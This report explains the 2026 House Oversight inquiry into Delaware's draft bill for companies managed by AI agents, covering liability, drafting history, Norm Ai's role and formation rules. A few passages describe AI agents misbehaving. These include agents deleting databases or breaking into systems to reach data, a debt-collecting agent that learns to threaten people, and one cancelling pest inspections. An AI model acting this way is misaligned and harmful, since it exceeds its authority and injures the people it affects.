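# The House Oversight inquiry into Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents

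## Delaware company law and the idea of a company run by an AI agent

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Matt Meyer, the governor of Delaware, about a plan to let artificial intelligence run companies. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer asked for documents, including details of safety assessments and of industry's part in the plan. The plan would create a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with software as its manager. It is a 36-page draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026. No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described how it would work.

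The fullest official account of the idea is *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), a magazine commentary by John Nay, chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. It describes the AIC as a separate legal entity in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs. The AIC would have a single owner, who must keep it funded but would mostly not be liable for its debts. It could operate only inside a supervised trial. Apart from the AI manager, most of these features are ordinary company law.

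### Companies, their owners and their debts

A legal entity is an organization that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. For example, a baker named Rosa might form a company, Rosa's Bakery LLC, that owns the oven and holds the lease. If the rent is late, the landlord's claim is against the company, and if Rosa sells the company, the lease continues.

Under the draft bill, the legal identity would belong to the company, not the AI agent. The company would hold the money and the contracts, and the agent would run it as a hired manager would. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, described the plan as offering AI agents "a legal identity of their own". The draft bill does count an AI agent as a "person", but only in its references to the manager.

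The "LLC" in the bakery's name stands for limited liability company, a common choice for small American businesses. The owners of an LLC are called members, and they can run the business themselves or appoint a manager. The AIC uses the same terms, but it has exactly one member and its manager must be an AI agent.

Limited liability is the rule that owners do not owe a company's debts merely because they own it. Suppose the bakery borrows $80,000 and fails with $15,000 in the bank. The lender can take the $15,000 and perhaps the oven, but not Rosa's house, because the company borrowed the money. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft bill's principal drafter, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that people form an LLC so that the owners are "not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity".

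The word "automatically" matters because Rosa is still liable for her own actions. If she personally guarantees the loan, or knocks down a cyclist while driving the delivery van, the company's existence does not protect her.

Legislatures grant limited liability because people invest more readily when they can lose only what they put in. If the company cannot pay its debts, the loss falls on those it owes. A bank can prepare for that risk by charging more interest or requiring a guarantee, but a cyclist hit by the company's van has no chance to negotiate beforehand.

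Courts sometimes set the protection aside and make an owner pay, which lawyers call veil piercing. If Rosa empties the company's account every evening, pays her mortgage out of it and leaves its suppliers with nothing to collect, a judge may order her to pay them. The tests differ by state, but judges usually look for an owner who treated the company's money as her own, underfunded the company or used it to cheat people. They rarely pierce the veil, and a creditor who can show only that the company has run out of money will normally lose.

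Claimants can also use the law of agency to reach someone with money. An agent, in this older legal sense, acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. Employers are the most familiar principals. They must pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if they did nothing wrong. So when the bakery's driver hits the cyclist, the bakery owes the damages, but Rosa does not, because the driver works for the company. The cyclist's lawyer might argue, however, that the company was itself Rosa's agent, acting on her orders, and that Rosa is liable as its principal.

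The draft bill would block that argument, and the related one that an AIC was merely its owner's instrument, as long as the AIC met a financial test. Fraud and some other conduct would still expose the owner to liability. American law has generally treated software as a tool. If the bakery's website charges a customer twice, the bakery owes a refund, and nobody asks whether the website was its agent. The draft bill would make the AI manager a legal agent of the AIC, so both meanings of "agent" would apply to it.

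Much of the dispute arises because a legal entity gives injured people a party to sue but also shields its owner from their claims. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez stress the first function, which is to provide "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Comer is concerned with the second. TechSpot reports his worry that an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful acts. Both descriptions are accurate. An injured person could sue an AIC, but the amount they could recover would depend on how much money the AIC held and on when a court could hold the member liable.

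### Software as a manager

Most people know AI as a chatbot, which answers typed questions. An AI agent carries out tasks. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that the agent is the "doer". Rosa might ask a chatbot to draft an email to a flour supplier, then read it and send it herself. If she told an AI agent to keep flour in stock for under $500 a week, it would check the shelves, compare prices, place the order and pay. Quinn's example is Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco where an AI agent decides on stock and prices and hires the staff.

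The draft bill defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts toward "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". "Predetermined" means that the agent does not choose its own goals. Because the definition excludes only "routine" supervision, a person can still step in occasionally, and a company whose owner checks the accounts once a month could still qualify. The definition does not specify how often an owner could intervene before the supervision became routine.

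Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, told Spotlight Delaware that an agent might, for example, email the wrong person, delete a whole database, or break into systems and reach data it was never meant to see. A human manager could do all of these things too, but can be sued and has savings and a career to lose. An AI agent can't be sued, so the company and its owner are the obvious parties to pursue for payment when it causes damage.

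Delaware proposes to test the idea in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited program in which approved firms test a product under supervision with some rules waived. For example, a city might let one firm run delivery robots on the sidewalks of two neighborhoods for a year, waiving the rule that every delivery vehicle needs a driver, if the firm reports each collision. An ordinary sandbox relaxes rules for firms that already have a legal form, but Delaware's 30-month sandbox would also create a new legal form available only within the program.

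The draft bill would give Delaware's Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about the transactions that an AIC carries out as part of its test. An Ohio flour mill that sold to an AIC after receiving the required disclosures, and was never paid, would have to sue in Delaware. The court's work includes disputes inside companies. Its judges sit without juries and can order people to do things as well as to pay money. If Rosa had a business partner who secretly steered a wedding order to his own rival bakery, she could ask a Chancery judge to make him hand over the profit. Large companies like the court because its long record of written decisions lets their lawyers predict how a case will end.

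### Why Delaware's choice matters elsewhere

Delaware has about a million residents and, by Quinn's figure, nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue. Most of these businesses operate elsewhere. A founder in Texas can form a Delaware company by filing a short document and paying a fee. The company needs no office in Delaware, only a registered agent, a local contact who accepts legal papers. Taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, so the state has a financial reason to keep its company law attractive.

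Delaware's company law applies to Delaware companies across the country because of the internal affairs rule. Under this rule, American courts generally settle questions about a company's inner workings, such as who controls it and what its managers owe its owners, under the law of the state where the owners formed it. If Rosa's Bakery is a Delaware LLC that operates only in Ohio, and two members have a dispute over the profits, an Ohio judge will apply Delaware law. Ohio's food-safety, wage and traffic laws still bind the bakery.

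Under the draft bill, Delaware law would govern more than an AIC's internal affairs. It would also cover the liability of the company's member (its owner) for the company's debts, the company's contracts unless they provide otherwise, and its liability for torts (wrongs such as negligence) unless the usual rules on choosing between states' laws require another state's law. The tort exception is broad, because courts often apply the law of the place where an injury happened. The provision on the member's liability could matter more. If someone were hurt in Ohio, they might prove under Ohio law that an AIC was at fault, but Delaware law would decide whether its owner had to pay. A Delaware statute cannot force an Ohio court to accept this, but courts in many states already look to the law of the state of formation to decide whether an owner is liable.

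The reach would be narrower during the trial because the sandbox is for tests in the Delaware market, although the committee in charge could make agreements with regulators elsewhere to let participants operate there. A permanent AIC law would reach further, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that she wants one if the trial goes well. She told a meeting in June 2026 that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox".

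Delaware's position also gives its officials some power over AI companies based elsewhere. OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. When it restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general negotiated over the terms alongside California's. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment to put safety and security first. Baker (2026) reported that Delaware's Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena a year later, after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

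Comer chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the chamber's main investigative body. A letter from the chair is a request that the recipient can lawfully decline, while a subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Such letters are common. The committee's list for August and September 2026 includes letters to the mayor of Los Angeles and the consulting firm McKinsey, and in March the committee wrote to California's governor about fraud in hospice programs.

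### Timeline

- 23 July 2025: The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) announces a joint resolution to develop an AI sandbox, which still needs legislation; CoastTV reports that Meyer has signed it.
- Late July 2025: The Delaware AI Commission, a state advisory body, backs a sandbox for AI agents with corporate governance as its first field, as Government Technology reports in *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* (2025).
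- April 2026: The billionaire Mark Cuban writes on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency with a steady value; Meyer replies "On it!" and links to the sandbox initiative.
- 2 June 2026: The draft bill bears this date.
- 30 June 2026: Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that a state committee has proposed the legislation and that its introduction is likely in 2027.
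- 14 July 2026: Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the AIC to a national audience in *Fortune*.
- 26 October 2026: Comer writes to Meyer and announces an investigation in a press release, which Targeted News Service carries the next day.
- 28 October 2026: TechSpot reports that Meyer's office is reviewing the letter.
- 19 November 2026: Quinn reports that the bill is still a draft and that nobody has introduced it in the General Assembly.

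## What Comer's letter asked for and what it alleged

Comer wrote to Governor Meyer rather than to the Delaware legislature. Nobody had introduced the draft bill there, so most records of how the plan came about were in the governor's administration. Meyer appointed Patibanda-Sanchez, whose office would run the trial.

Comer's broadest request was for documents on the administration's efforts to create the new entity, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica article. Software wrote the summary and the site published it before any human read it, so it is a guide to Comer's points but not his exact words. A request this broad would normally cover earlier drafts of the bill, emails with outside lawyers and meeting notes.

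According to TechSpot, Comer also asked about any safety assessments the state had done and about industry's involvement, which could include companies' comments on the draft and their meetings with officials. Meyer had two weeks from the date of the letter, until 9 November, to respond.

Some of Comer's allegations are about how an AIC would affect injured people's claims, and anyone can check these against the draft bill. He also makes allegations about how Delaware's officials developed the plan, but most of the evidence for or against those is in the records he requested.

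### Whether owners could avoid paying for harm

Comer's central allegation is that the AIC would help human owners escape legal responsibility when an AI acts recklessly or harmfully. Le Fil IA reports that he asserted this outright and added that the arrangement invited abuse.

The argument starts with human managers, who can be held personally liable. Suppose Rosa hires Tom to manage her bakery, and he keeps selling cream cakes after the refrigerator breaks, and thirty customers fall ill. The customers can sue Tom as well as the bakery, and that risk gives him a reason to throw the cakes away.

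In an AIC, an AI agent would make Tom's decision, and the customers could normally collect only from the company. If the company held $50,000 and their claims came to $200,000, they would be $150,000 short. Comer concludes that the owner could profit from risks the agent takes without answering for the harm.

An owner with bad intentions could go further. For example, a lender might give an agent a target for collecting overdue loans and let it discover that threats work. A human debt collector might refuse to threaten people or later testify about the lender's instructions. If an agent made the threats, the lender could say that it had only told the agent to collect the money.

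The allegation assumes that an owner would keep limited liability even after choosing the agent and setting its goals, and that the company would not have enough money to pay for the damage. The draft bill addresses the first assumption with exceptions to the owner's protection and the second with a financial test, so the strength of the allegation depends on how well those provisions would work.

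Comer also fears that the AIC would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from the consequences of dangerous decisions, according to Le Fil IA. TechSpot notes that an AIC's single member could be an entity as well as a person. An AI developer could therefore own an AIC, supply the agent that runs it and take the profit. If the agent caused $10 million of damage and the AIC had only $1 million, the developer would lose what it had put into the AIC but could keep the rest of its money. Limited liability would also protect the developer's own investors from the developer's debts.

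Large companies already put risky projects into subsidiaries for this reason. The allegation counts against the AIC in particular only if the new entity would protect a developer more than an ordinary subsidiary does. The draft bill's limit on treating an AIC as its owner's agent is one provision that might provide that extra protection.

A developer might also sell its agent to AICs that other people own. Limited liability alone would not shield the developer in that case, because it protects a company's owners, not its suppliers. The sick customers could try to sue the developer for supplying a defective product. Comer's allegation about AI firms therefore applies most directly to a firm that owns the AIC.

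### How Delaware developed the plan

The committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation of "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the Delaware initiative. The wording presents harm as a possibility but the lack of transparency as a fact.

The plan's existence was public, since Delaware had announced the sandbox and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez had described the AIC in *Fortune*. The complaint makes more sense if it concerns the work behind the plan, such as who asked for particular clauses and what advice officials received. One could complete the argument by noting that Delaware influences other states and that most of the people its company law affects cannot vote for its legislators, so its officials should at least explain how they reached their rules.

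Le Fil IA reports that Comer fears opaque interests behind states' AI initiatives are seeking anticompetitive regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He argues that companies with a stake in AI-run businesses helped write the rules for such businesses, that the public does not know what those companies asked for, and that the rules may favor them over their competitors.

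Rules could favor large developers over start-ups, or AICs over businesses with human managers. If a state required every AIC to hold $5 million, a large developer could easily comply, but a start-up with a better agent might not be able to. If AICs carried less liability than other companies, a bakery run by a person would bear costs that its AI-run competitor avoided.

The $5 million requirement also shows that Comer's allegations can conflict. Someone worried about unpaid victims would want AICs to hold more money, but a high requirement might keep small firms out, which could look like evidence of capture.

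The chief executive of an AI company wrote the *Fortune* article with Delaware's Secretary of State, so part of industry's role is already public. The article is evidence of cooperation, but proving capture would require showing that a firm had obtained a provision that benefited it at its competitors' expense. According to Le Fil IA, Comer expressed a fear of capture, and he could look for supporting evidence in the records of industry involvement.

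Comer's request does not say whether Delaware made any safety assessments. The reasoning is that an AI agent can do a lot of damage before a person notices, so a state should study the risks before it lets one run a company. An assessment might test whether an agent that Rosa had told to cut costs would cancel the bakery's pest inspections. It might also estimate how much a bad mistake would cost, which would help the state decide how much money an AIC should hold.

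The disagreement is partly about how much a state should know before it begins a trial in which real suppliers and customers could lose money. A supporter of the plan could argue that the sandbox is itself a safety assessment, since its purpose is to find out how companies run by AI agents behave under supervision.

### The authority for the inquiry and the threat of legislation

House Rule X lets the Oversight Committee investigate any matter at any time, and its chair can begin an inquiry by letter without a vote. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) attributes the questions to the committee, but Comer, as chair, did not need the other members' agreement to ask them.

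The Constitution limits what the House can investigate, whatever the House's own rules allow. Congress has no general power to supervise state governments, and the Supreme Court has treated its power to investigate as an aid to its other work, above all making laws. An inquiry into a state's draft bill must therefore relate to something Congress could do, such as pass a federal law on the same subject.

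According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, a category that includes much more than AICs. A narrow federal law might forbid states to create companies without a human manager, or make the owners of such companies liable for the harm the companies do. A broad one might stop states from waiving any rules for AI firms, which would also affect programs such as a trial of AI in medical clinics. Either would involve preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

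The warning is unusual because proposals for federal preemption in AI have mostly targeted state laws that place duties on AI companies, and the companies have often supported those proposals. Delaware's plan would instead give the companies a new option, so a federal law that blocked it would take something away from the industry, unless it also blocked state rules that AI companies dislike.

Comer may not be the one to pursue such a law. He sent the letter eight days before the 3 November midterm elections, with a deadline six days after them. In *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, Sprunt (2026) identifies Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, as the committee's incoming chair.

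### Comer's other AI inquiries

Comer has been asking governments about AI since his first month as chair. In January 2023, he and Frank Lucas, then chair of the House Science Committee, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 17 questions about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (Edwards, 2023, *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*). The Biden administration had published the blueprint, a set of principles, three months earlier. Like Delaware's plan at the time of his inquiry, the blueprint was not legally binding.

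Comer wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 8 May 2026 to find out whether Altman's personal investments had influenced OpenAI's business decisions. ArcaMax reports that the committee was investigating potential conflicts of interest where money from nonprofit corporations goes into start-ups and other for-profit companies. Comer requested a briefing by 22 May from the OpenAI official who oversees conflicts of interest among its officers and directors.

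According to Hoodline's *Comer Puts Sam Altman on the Hot Seat Over OpenAI Money Trail* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, Comer asked in that letter for all documents and communications, going back to 2015, connected with an internal audit committee that had reviewed possible conflicts. He wrote while a federal court in Oakland was hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had founded with Altman and others. Testimony in the case had already raised questions about how the company was run.

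The House Oversight Committee's *Letters* page lists a letter from Comer to Washington, D.C.'s Department of Buildings dated 10 September 2026, less than seven weeks before his letter to Meyer. The city planned to send out vehicles with panoramic cameras and use AI to find vacant properties and buildings in poor repair. The committee described this as "AI surveillance" of property owners and said Comer was investigating it as part of its oversight of the city's housing policies. Comer had a stronger legal basis for this inquiry, because the Constitution gives Congress direct authority over the District of Columbia but not over Delaware.

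## Who drafted Delaware's plan and how

The plan went from a Delaware legislative resolution to the draft bill in about eleven months. A public commission, the Secretary of State, a corporate lawyer and the company Norm Ai all took part. The commission left a fairly full public record, but the others left much less, which is relevant to Comer's complaints about secrecy and industry influence.

### The resolution and the AI Commission

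The legislature began the work with House Joint Resolution 7. According to *HJR 7* (2025), a page on the state legislation tracker Open States, the House passed the resolution 40 to 0 on 26 June 2025, a day after its introduction. The Senate passed it 21 to 0 four days later, and Meyer signed it on 23 July. Two of the five sponsors were Republicans, so the project began with support from Comer's party in Delaware.

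The resolution directed the Delaware AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a framework for testing AI agents. These votes did not approve companies run by AI. The Commission had to give state leaders a written report by 2 January 2026, according to the machine-written summary in BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025). When the Delaware Department of State announced the signing, it went further and promised that the Commission would draft comprehensive legislation by January.

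The legislature created the Commission by resolution in 2024. State Representative Krista Griffith, a Democrat and the resolution's main sponsor, chairs it. Under the Delaware Code, the chair must supervise the preparation of meeting notices, agendas and minutes, which document the Commission's formal work.

The Commission approved work on the sandbox at its quarterly meeting on 25 July 2025, two days after Meyer signed the resolution. *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* describes the discussion. Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's procedures had various "human touches". She asked whether the state should allow it, and said officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer". Callahan, a former tech entrepreneur on the Commission, said a sandbox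 would have regulators and the public "involved from the start".

Callahan later chaired the subcommittee that worked on the sandbox. The Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* page lists 15 members, including three state legislators, a lawyer from the Attorney General's office and someone from the Delaware Healthcare Association. Another member is Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, which would hear disputes about AICs' test transactions. The page gives no employer or office for six members, including Callahan.

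### The Secretary of State's group and the draft bill

Patibanda-Sanchez also formed her own group to study how a sandbox might be structured. Griffith disclosed this in a single sentence of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), which she sent to the governor and legislators on 22 December. The Secretary had briefed Callahan's subcommittee on the group's work, and the subcommittee planned to refine those ideas into draft legislation "in coming weeks". So at least some of the design came from the Secretary's group before it reached the public body. The report does not name any of the group's members.

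The annual report doesn't mention a new kind of company either. It describes a sandbox for testing AI agents and their use in corporate governance. That could have meant, for example, letting an ordinary Delaware company hand some of its directors' work to software for a year. The draft bill of 2 June 2026, five months after the January target, went further and proposed a new kind of company, the AIC. The AIC worries Comer more than any other part of the plan, and the Commission's published papers do not show who first proposed it.

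John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, practices at Richards, Layton and Finger, a large Wilmington firm that specializes in Delaware company law. It is normal in Delaware for a private lawyer to write such a bill. A committee of the state bar association drafts most of the yearly amendments to the corporation statute, and legislators usually adopt them with few changes. The state gets expert drafting at no cost, and the lawyers may later earn fees by advising clients on the legal forms they designed.

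The word "principal" implies that other people contributed. The initials DLS appear at the top of each page of the text for the Delaware General Assembly. They probably stand for the Division of Legislative Services, the legislature's staff office. The space for a sponsor's name is blank.

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do "anything that a company can do", including signing contracts and filing lawsuits. When the reporter asked whether that covered a risky business such as a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not believe a company would do it in practice. He was relying on companies' good sense and on the officials who would decide which tests to admit.

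### Norm Ai's part in the plan

Spotlight Delaware's article of 30 June did not mention Norm Ai, and its reporter could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan. The public learned of the company's role two weeks later, when the draft bill was six weeks old, from a commentary in *Fortune* by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. They wrote that a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" was developing the "framework for industry engagement with AICs".

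That phrase is vague. It could mean that Norm Ai recruits companies for the trial and collects their comments, or that it works on the rules they would have to follow. Other descriptions give the company a larger role:

- Norm Ai's website introduces the Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez article as announcing the company's partnership with the state "proposing the AIC".
- PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, a trade news report, has the partnership developing the whole initiative, in collaboration with the Secretary of State's office.
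- The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a lawyer's newsletter, goes furthest. It has the statute "drafted alongside Norm Ai" and the Secretary engaging the company to help design the entity.

The newsletter cites no contract or correspondence to support its version. The *Fortune* wording is the most reliable of the four because the Secretary of State put her name to it. It does not establish that Norm Ai wrote any clause of the bill.

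A day after the commentary appeared, Stan raised the concern that its two authors were the official who would run the program and the founder of the firm building it. They had ended the commentary by inviting other companies that make AI agents to "develop the AIC framework with us". The invitation makes the arrangement less exclusive, but it also means that the firms the framework would govern are helping to write it.

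### What Norm Ai sells

Nay founded Norm Ai in July 2023. Its home page, *Agentic Law*, describes AI agents that do legal and compliance work, a consulting service and an affiliated law firm called Norm Law. The company also advertises that it governs other AI agents in regulated fields. It says its customers together manage more than $35 trillion, so they are mostly large financial institutions. Investors led by Khosla Ventures put in $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, according to *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (Dina, 2026), published on 7 July 2026, a week before the *Fortune* commentary.

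The company could profit from AICs because each would have to log its activities. Suppose Rosa's bakery were an AIC and its AI manager signed a $40,000 contract for flour. If the bakery later refused to pay, a judge might need to know whether the manager had authority to sign. The Innovation Attorney explains how Norm Ai's products would be used to answer that question. The company's staff would write an agent's limits into its software, such as a ban on contracts above $10,000 without approval. A second AI system would then check every action against those limits and record the result. Lawyers at Norm Law could review the largest deals.

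Every AIC would need something that did this job, though it would not have to buy it from Norm Ai. If 10,000 AICs each paid a hypothetical $5,000 a year for such a service, the annual market would be worth $50 million. The trial would be far smaller because a state committee would have to approve each test. A seller would gain more from a permanent law, and more still if other states copied it.

Norm Ai had prepared for this market before the draft bill existed. In April 2026 it launched a research lab to build what Norm Ai's *An effort toward bringing AI agents into the legal fold* calls legal infrastructure for AI agents, aiming to align them with "democratically determined law". The same phrase appears in the *Fortune* commentary published three months later under the names of Nay and the Secretary of State. This small overlap suggests that some of the company's thinking went into the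 state's public case for the AIC.

Norm Ai differs from the companies Comer seems to have in mind when he describes AI firms escaping the consequences of dangerous decisions, because it is a compliance business and earns money when its customers have duties to meet. It would want a strong liability shield so that people would form AICs, but it would also want AICs to face demanding rules on records and supervision.

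### Revenue and competition with other states

Delaware has a financial reason to want the AIC. Taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

The financial benefit to the state would take time to become large. The draft bill sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 10,000 of them would pay $10 million. That is 0.5% of $2 billion, and less than 0.2% of the state's total revenue. The net gain would be smaller, because some owners would otherwise have formed an ordinary Delaware company and paid tax on that. The state also couldn't make much from application fees, because the draft limits them to roughly what the program costs to run.

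If the number of AICs one day reached a tenth of the nearly 2.3 million businesses registered in Delaware, they would pay the state about $230 million a year, more than a tenth of what it now collects from companies. Nobody knows whether there is that much demand.

Protecting Delaware's existing revenue may matter more. Losing 1% of it to rivals would cost the state $20 million a year, twice what 10,000 AICs would bring in. Elon Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Chancery judge struck down his pay package, and he has urged other companies to leave Delaware. States also compete over new legal forms. Quinn notes that several already recognize businesses governed through blockchain software, which records transactions on a shared ledger and can carry out agreed rules automatically.

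Officials have openly courted the industry since the start. In the 2025 announcement, Patibanda-Sanchez told "global AI leaders" that Delaware was "where you want to be". Meyer took the same approach in April 2026, replying "On it!" to a post by Mark Cuban and linking to the sandbox program. The program was already nine months old, so Cuban's post can't have prompted the plan, but the reply shows that Meyer was happy to present it as an answer to a billionaire's request.

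Supporters also give a reason unrelated to money. Callahan told the June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that it was unclear who was accountable when such agents made mistakes. He saw this as a problem for "ordinary Delawareans" who deal with the agents. Jeff Spiegelman, a Republican sponsor of the resolution, also hoped that a successful AI sandbox would lead Delaware to use sandboxes in other regulated industries.

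### Whether officials drafted the plan in secret

Comer's complaint about transparency is wrong if he means that Delaware hid the plan. Legislators voted on the resolution in public. The Delaware AI Commission listed the sandbox subcommittee's meetings in advance on its website, including one on 1 October 2025. A reporter covered the June 2026 meeting, and Spotlight Delaware posted the full draft bill that month, long before any legislator had introduced it. In many states, residents first see a bill on the day it is introduced.

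The draft also drew public criticism quickly. On 8 July, more than three months before Comer's letter, Jenkins (2026) asked in *Alternative Entities*, a post on a website for corporate lawyers, why anyone would want to protect from liability "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also pointed readers to Ann Lipton, a law professor who doubted that the AIC would shield its owners as intended.

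But much less has been published about the choices that led to the draft. The annual report mentions the Secretary's group, but not who belonged to it, how often it met or what it recommended. Neither Nay nor Zeberkiewicz is on the Commission's list of subcommittee members, although they have the clearest roles in the plan of anyone outside government. They may have worked through the Secretary's group or directly with her staff, but the Commission's papers don't show which.

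Norm Ai's partnership with the state is also hard to examine. The commentary gives no start date or terms. It does not disclose whether the state pays Norm Ai, whether Norm Ai pays for any of the work, or whether the company has promised not to sell services to firms in the trial. Such a partnership does not require a contract, but an informal one would have fewer rules about conflicts of interest.

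The state has not named all the interested companies. In July 2025 the Department of State announced that "top tech firms on the West Coast" were eager to take part, and encouraged others to contact the Secretary's office. The office's emails and calendars would show which firms these were and what they asked for. According to TechSpot, Comer's request covers industry's involvement, so it addresses this gap in the record.

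Quinn's article raises another transparency problem, which is that the draft would exempt many sandbox records from Delaware's public-records law. The exemption would apply to papers companies submit once the trial is running. It gives officials no grounds for withholding records of how they wrote the plan.

Comer's allegation is about half right. Anyone who followed the Commission could have known that Delaware was designing a sandbox for AI agents and could have read the result, but the Commission's papers don't show who persuaded the state to create a new company with limited liability or what the alternatives were.

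### What would show regulatory capture

Norm Ai had access to officials and stood to gain from the plan. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but it is also true of many companies that advise governments on technical subjects. Officials who want to regulate AI agents have to talk to people who build them.

Proof of capture would have to come from particular clauses, such as the one on the activity log. Suppose that an early draft required only that an AIC keep its records for several years, and that after a message from Norm Ai the text required a second AI system to check every action as it happened. Norm Ai sells such a system, so the change would help it more than most of its rivals. If the officials had no other reason for the change, that would be strong evidence of capture. If instead the log was in Zeberkiewicz's first version, before Norm Ai joined, the match between the rule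 and the product would mean very little, because almost anyone designing a trial of AI managers would want a record of what they did. Investigators would therefore learn more from earlier drafts, with dates and comments on them, than from the list of meetings.

Some of the public evidence points away from capture. Callahan and Allan Kyle, another subcommittee member, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which state rules applicants would want to escape. "We'll find out when people apply," Callahan said. If companies had been lobbying the subcommittee for particular waivers, its chair could presumably have named one. But the remark does not cover requests to the Secretary's office. The draft's application rules also give no firm a monopoly. Any entity organized under Delaware law could apply if it met the conditions, and applicants would not have to buy monitoring software from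 an approved supplier.

The greater risk may come after the bill passes, because the draft leaves many details to the people who would run the program. They could add conditions for admission, and the Secretary of State would set the minimum capital each AIC must hold. A high minimum could keep start-ups out. The governor would appoint four of the Sandbox Committee's ten voting members and the Secretary would appoint two, and six votes would be enough to act. Two of the governor's four appointees would need experience in developing or implementing AI, and the section that creates these seats does not bar people whose employers sell services to AICs.

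The committee's rules would also be exempt from the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which governs how Delaware agencies make regulations and lets courts review them. A company that wanted a favorable logging standard could ask the committee for it, with less public notice than a bill in the legislature would get. The documents Comer requested in October 2026 could not show whether a company had done so, because nobody has written the rules yet.

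## How an AI-run company would be formed and managed

The draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly has two main parts. Chapter 80 sets up the trial. Chapter 81 is the company law for AICs and covers how to form one, who may own it and which decisions belong to the AI agent. On most of these points, an AIC's founder would have less freedom than the founder of an ordinary Delaware LLC.

Suppose a programmer named Joan has an AI agent that writes good software, and she wants it to run a business selling coding services. She would first have to form another company. Section 81-102 allows an individual to own an AIC, but no individual could own one directly during the trial, because Chapter 80 admits only entities organized in Delaware and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Joan therefore forms Harbor Software LLC, which applies to the trial. Once the Sandbox Committee approves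 the application, Harbor Software creates the AIC and becomes its member.

An AI agent could not form the company itself, despite the title of Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (2026). Under § 81-201 the future member forms the company, and under § 81-111 whoever signs the filing affirms its accuracy under penalty of perjury. Cawley's headline adds that the business would need only one human, which is closer to the truth because an AIC must give its registered agent the name of a member representative, who must be a living person.

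### Filing the certificate

Harbor Software would create the AIC by filing a certificate of formation with the Secretary of State. Section 81-201 requires six items and forbids any others:

- the AIC's name
- the member's name
- the address of the registered office
- the name and address of the registered agent
- a statement that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business
- a statement of purpose

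The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires an LLC's certificate to list only a name, a registered office and a registered agent, though founders can add whatever they like. An LLC can therefore keep its owners off the public record. An AIC would have to disclose its owners, but not the people behind them. Anyone who looked up Joan's AIC would find Harbor Software LLC, whose own certificate need not mention Joan. The AIC's certificate also could not identify the AI agent or its developer, even if the founder wanted it to.

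Joan picks the name Harbor Code AIC. Section 81-106 requires the name to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or its abbreviation, much as an LLC's name must include "LLC". The section also bans the words "bank" and "trust" from the name, although an LLC may use "trust".

An LLC can act as its own registered agent under the Delaware Code, but an AIC would have to use one that serves more than 50 other entities that are not AICs and has a human officer generally present at its Delaware office. Under § 81-109, the registered agent would have to forward legal papers to both the AIC and the member representative. If a customer sued Harbor Code, Joan would receive the papers even if the AI agent ignored them.

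### The statement of purpose

Section 81-203 allows an AIC any lawful purpose except banking, which is also the rule for LLCs. Unlike an LLC, an AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" description of its business, and § 81-204 gives it only the powers it needs to carry on that business.

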